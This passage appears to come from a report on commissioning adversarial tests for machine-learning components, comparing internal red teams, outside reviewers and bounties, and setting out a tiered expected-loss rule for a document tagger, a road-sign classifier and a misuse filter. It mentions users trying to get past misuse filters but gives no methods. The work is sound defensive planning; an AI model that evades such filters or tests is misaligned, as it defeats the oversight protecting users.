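Several designs work better together. An internal red team has access to the system but little independence. A reviewer who tries a strong attack on 50 signs adds some independence and costs much less than a separate test programme. A bounty attracts independent attackers who see very little of the system, so it makes more sense after a white-box test than in place of one.

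The Boeing case is also a reason not to pick a design from the table by its label. The FAA's arrangement formally placed internal reviewers with full access under an outside regulator that could refuse approval, but the regulator lacked the information it needed to use that power. A customer could guard against this by asking, for each design, how bad news would reach the person who can reject the component.

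### A tiered rule for three components

A tiered rule can match the testing design to the expected loss from a weak component, which is the chance of exploitation times the harm. It resembles the sliding scale in IEC 61508, but its tiers account for what attackers stand to gain.

| Component | Chance of exploitation | Harm | Expected loss | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tagger | 1% | £5,000 | £50 | Developer's own test |
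| Road-sign classifier | 1% | £20 million | £200,000 | Yearly outside test, with checks between |
| Misuse filter | Nearly 100% | £10 million | About £10 million | Several outside tests, before and after release |

The document tagger labels a company's files as invoices, contracts or letters. Somebody who makes it mislabel a file gains almost nothing, and an employee can correct the label. Its developer could run a public AI agent against it, record the result and explain in a paragraph why no outsider took part. Even a £500 agent test costs more than the expected loss from one tagger, so the test makes sense only if many customers use the same model. But the tier has to depend on the use. If the company later uses the tags to control who can open confidential files, a thief has a reason to attack, and the tagger needs a new threat model and probably an outside test.

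The expected loss for the road-sign classifier is above £134,000, the level at which a full outside test paid for itself in the earlier example. The vehicle maker would commission a full test each year, starting before it first accepts the classifier. The test would include access to the weights and a trial in the car. For the shorter checks on later versions, the firm would run its own attacks and send the complete logs to the same evaluator, who would attack only a sample of signs. The vehicle maker could avoid the outside test only by convincing the assessor that a misread sign would do little harm in its cars.

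If the vehicle maker thinks an attack is half as likely, the expected loss drops to £100,000, below the threshold. People can easily disagree by that much about how often criminals will attack road signs. The maker should therefore need approval for its estimate from the assessor, who has no launch date to meet. A cautious rule would also place a component near the boundary in the higher tier until there is some record of attacks.

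The misuse filter faces attackers every day, because anyone with an account can try to get past it and share whatever works. It may also change every few weeks, so a yearly test would soon be out of date. The developer therefore needs an internal red team that attacks every version, with embedded evaluators who can see its logs and run their own white-box attacks. Before each major release, a separate outside team would attack the filter for a fixed number of days. It would use both skilled people and automated search, and would work partly from accounts under ordinary names.

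After release, a standing bounty would pay for new ways past the filter, and a regulator could add unannounced checks of the public version. The developer and evaluators would agree in advance on a maximum attack success rate for release, and someone outside the product line would have the authority to enforce it. If a filter already in use exceeded that rate, the same person could restrict the model's riskiest features while engineers repaired the filter, because switching off the whole model might harm many innocent users.
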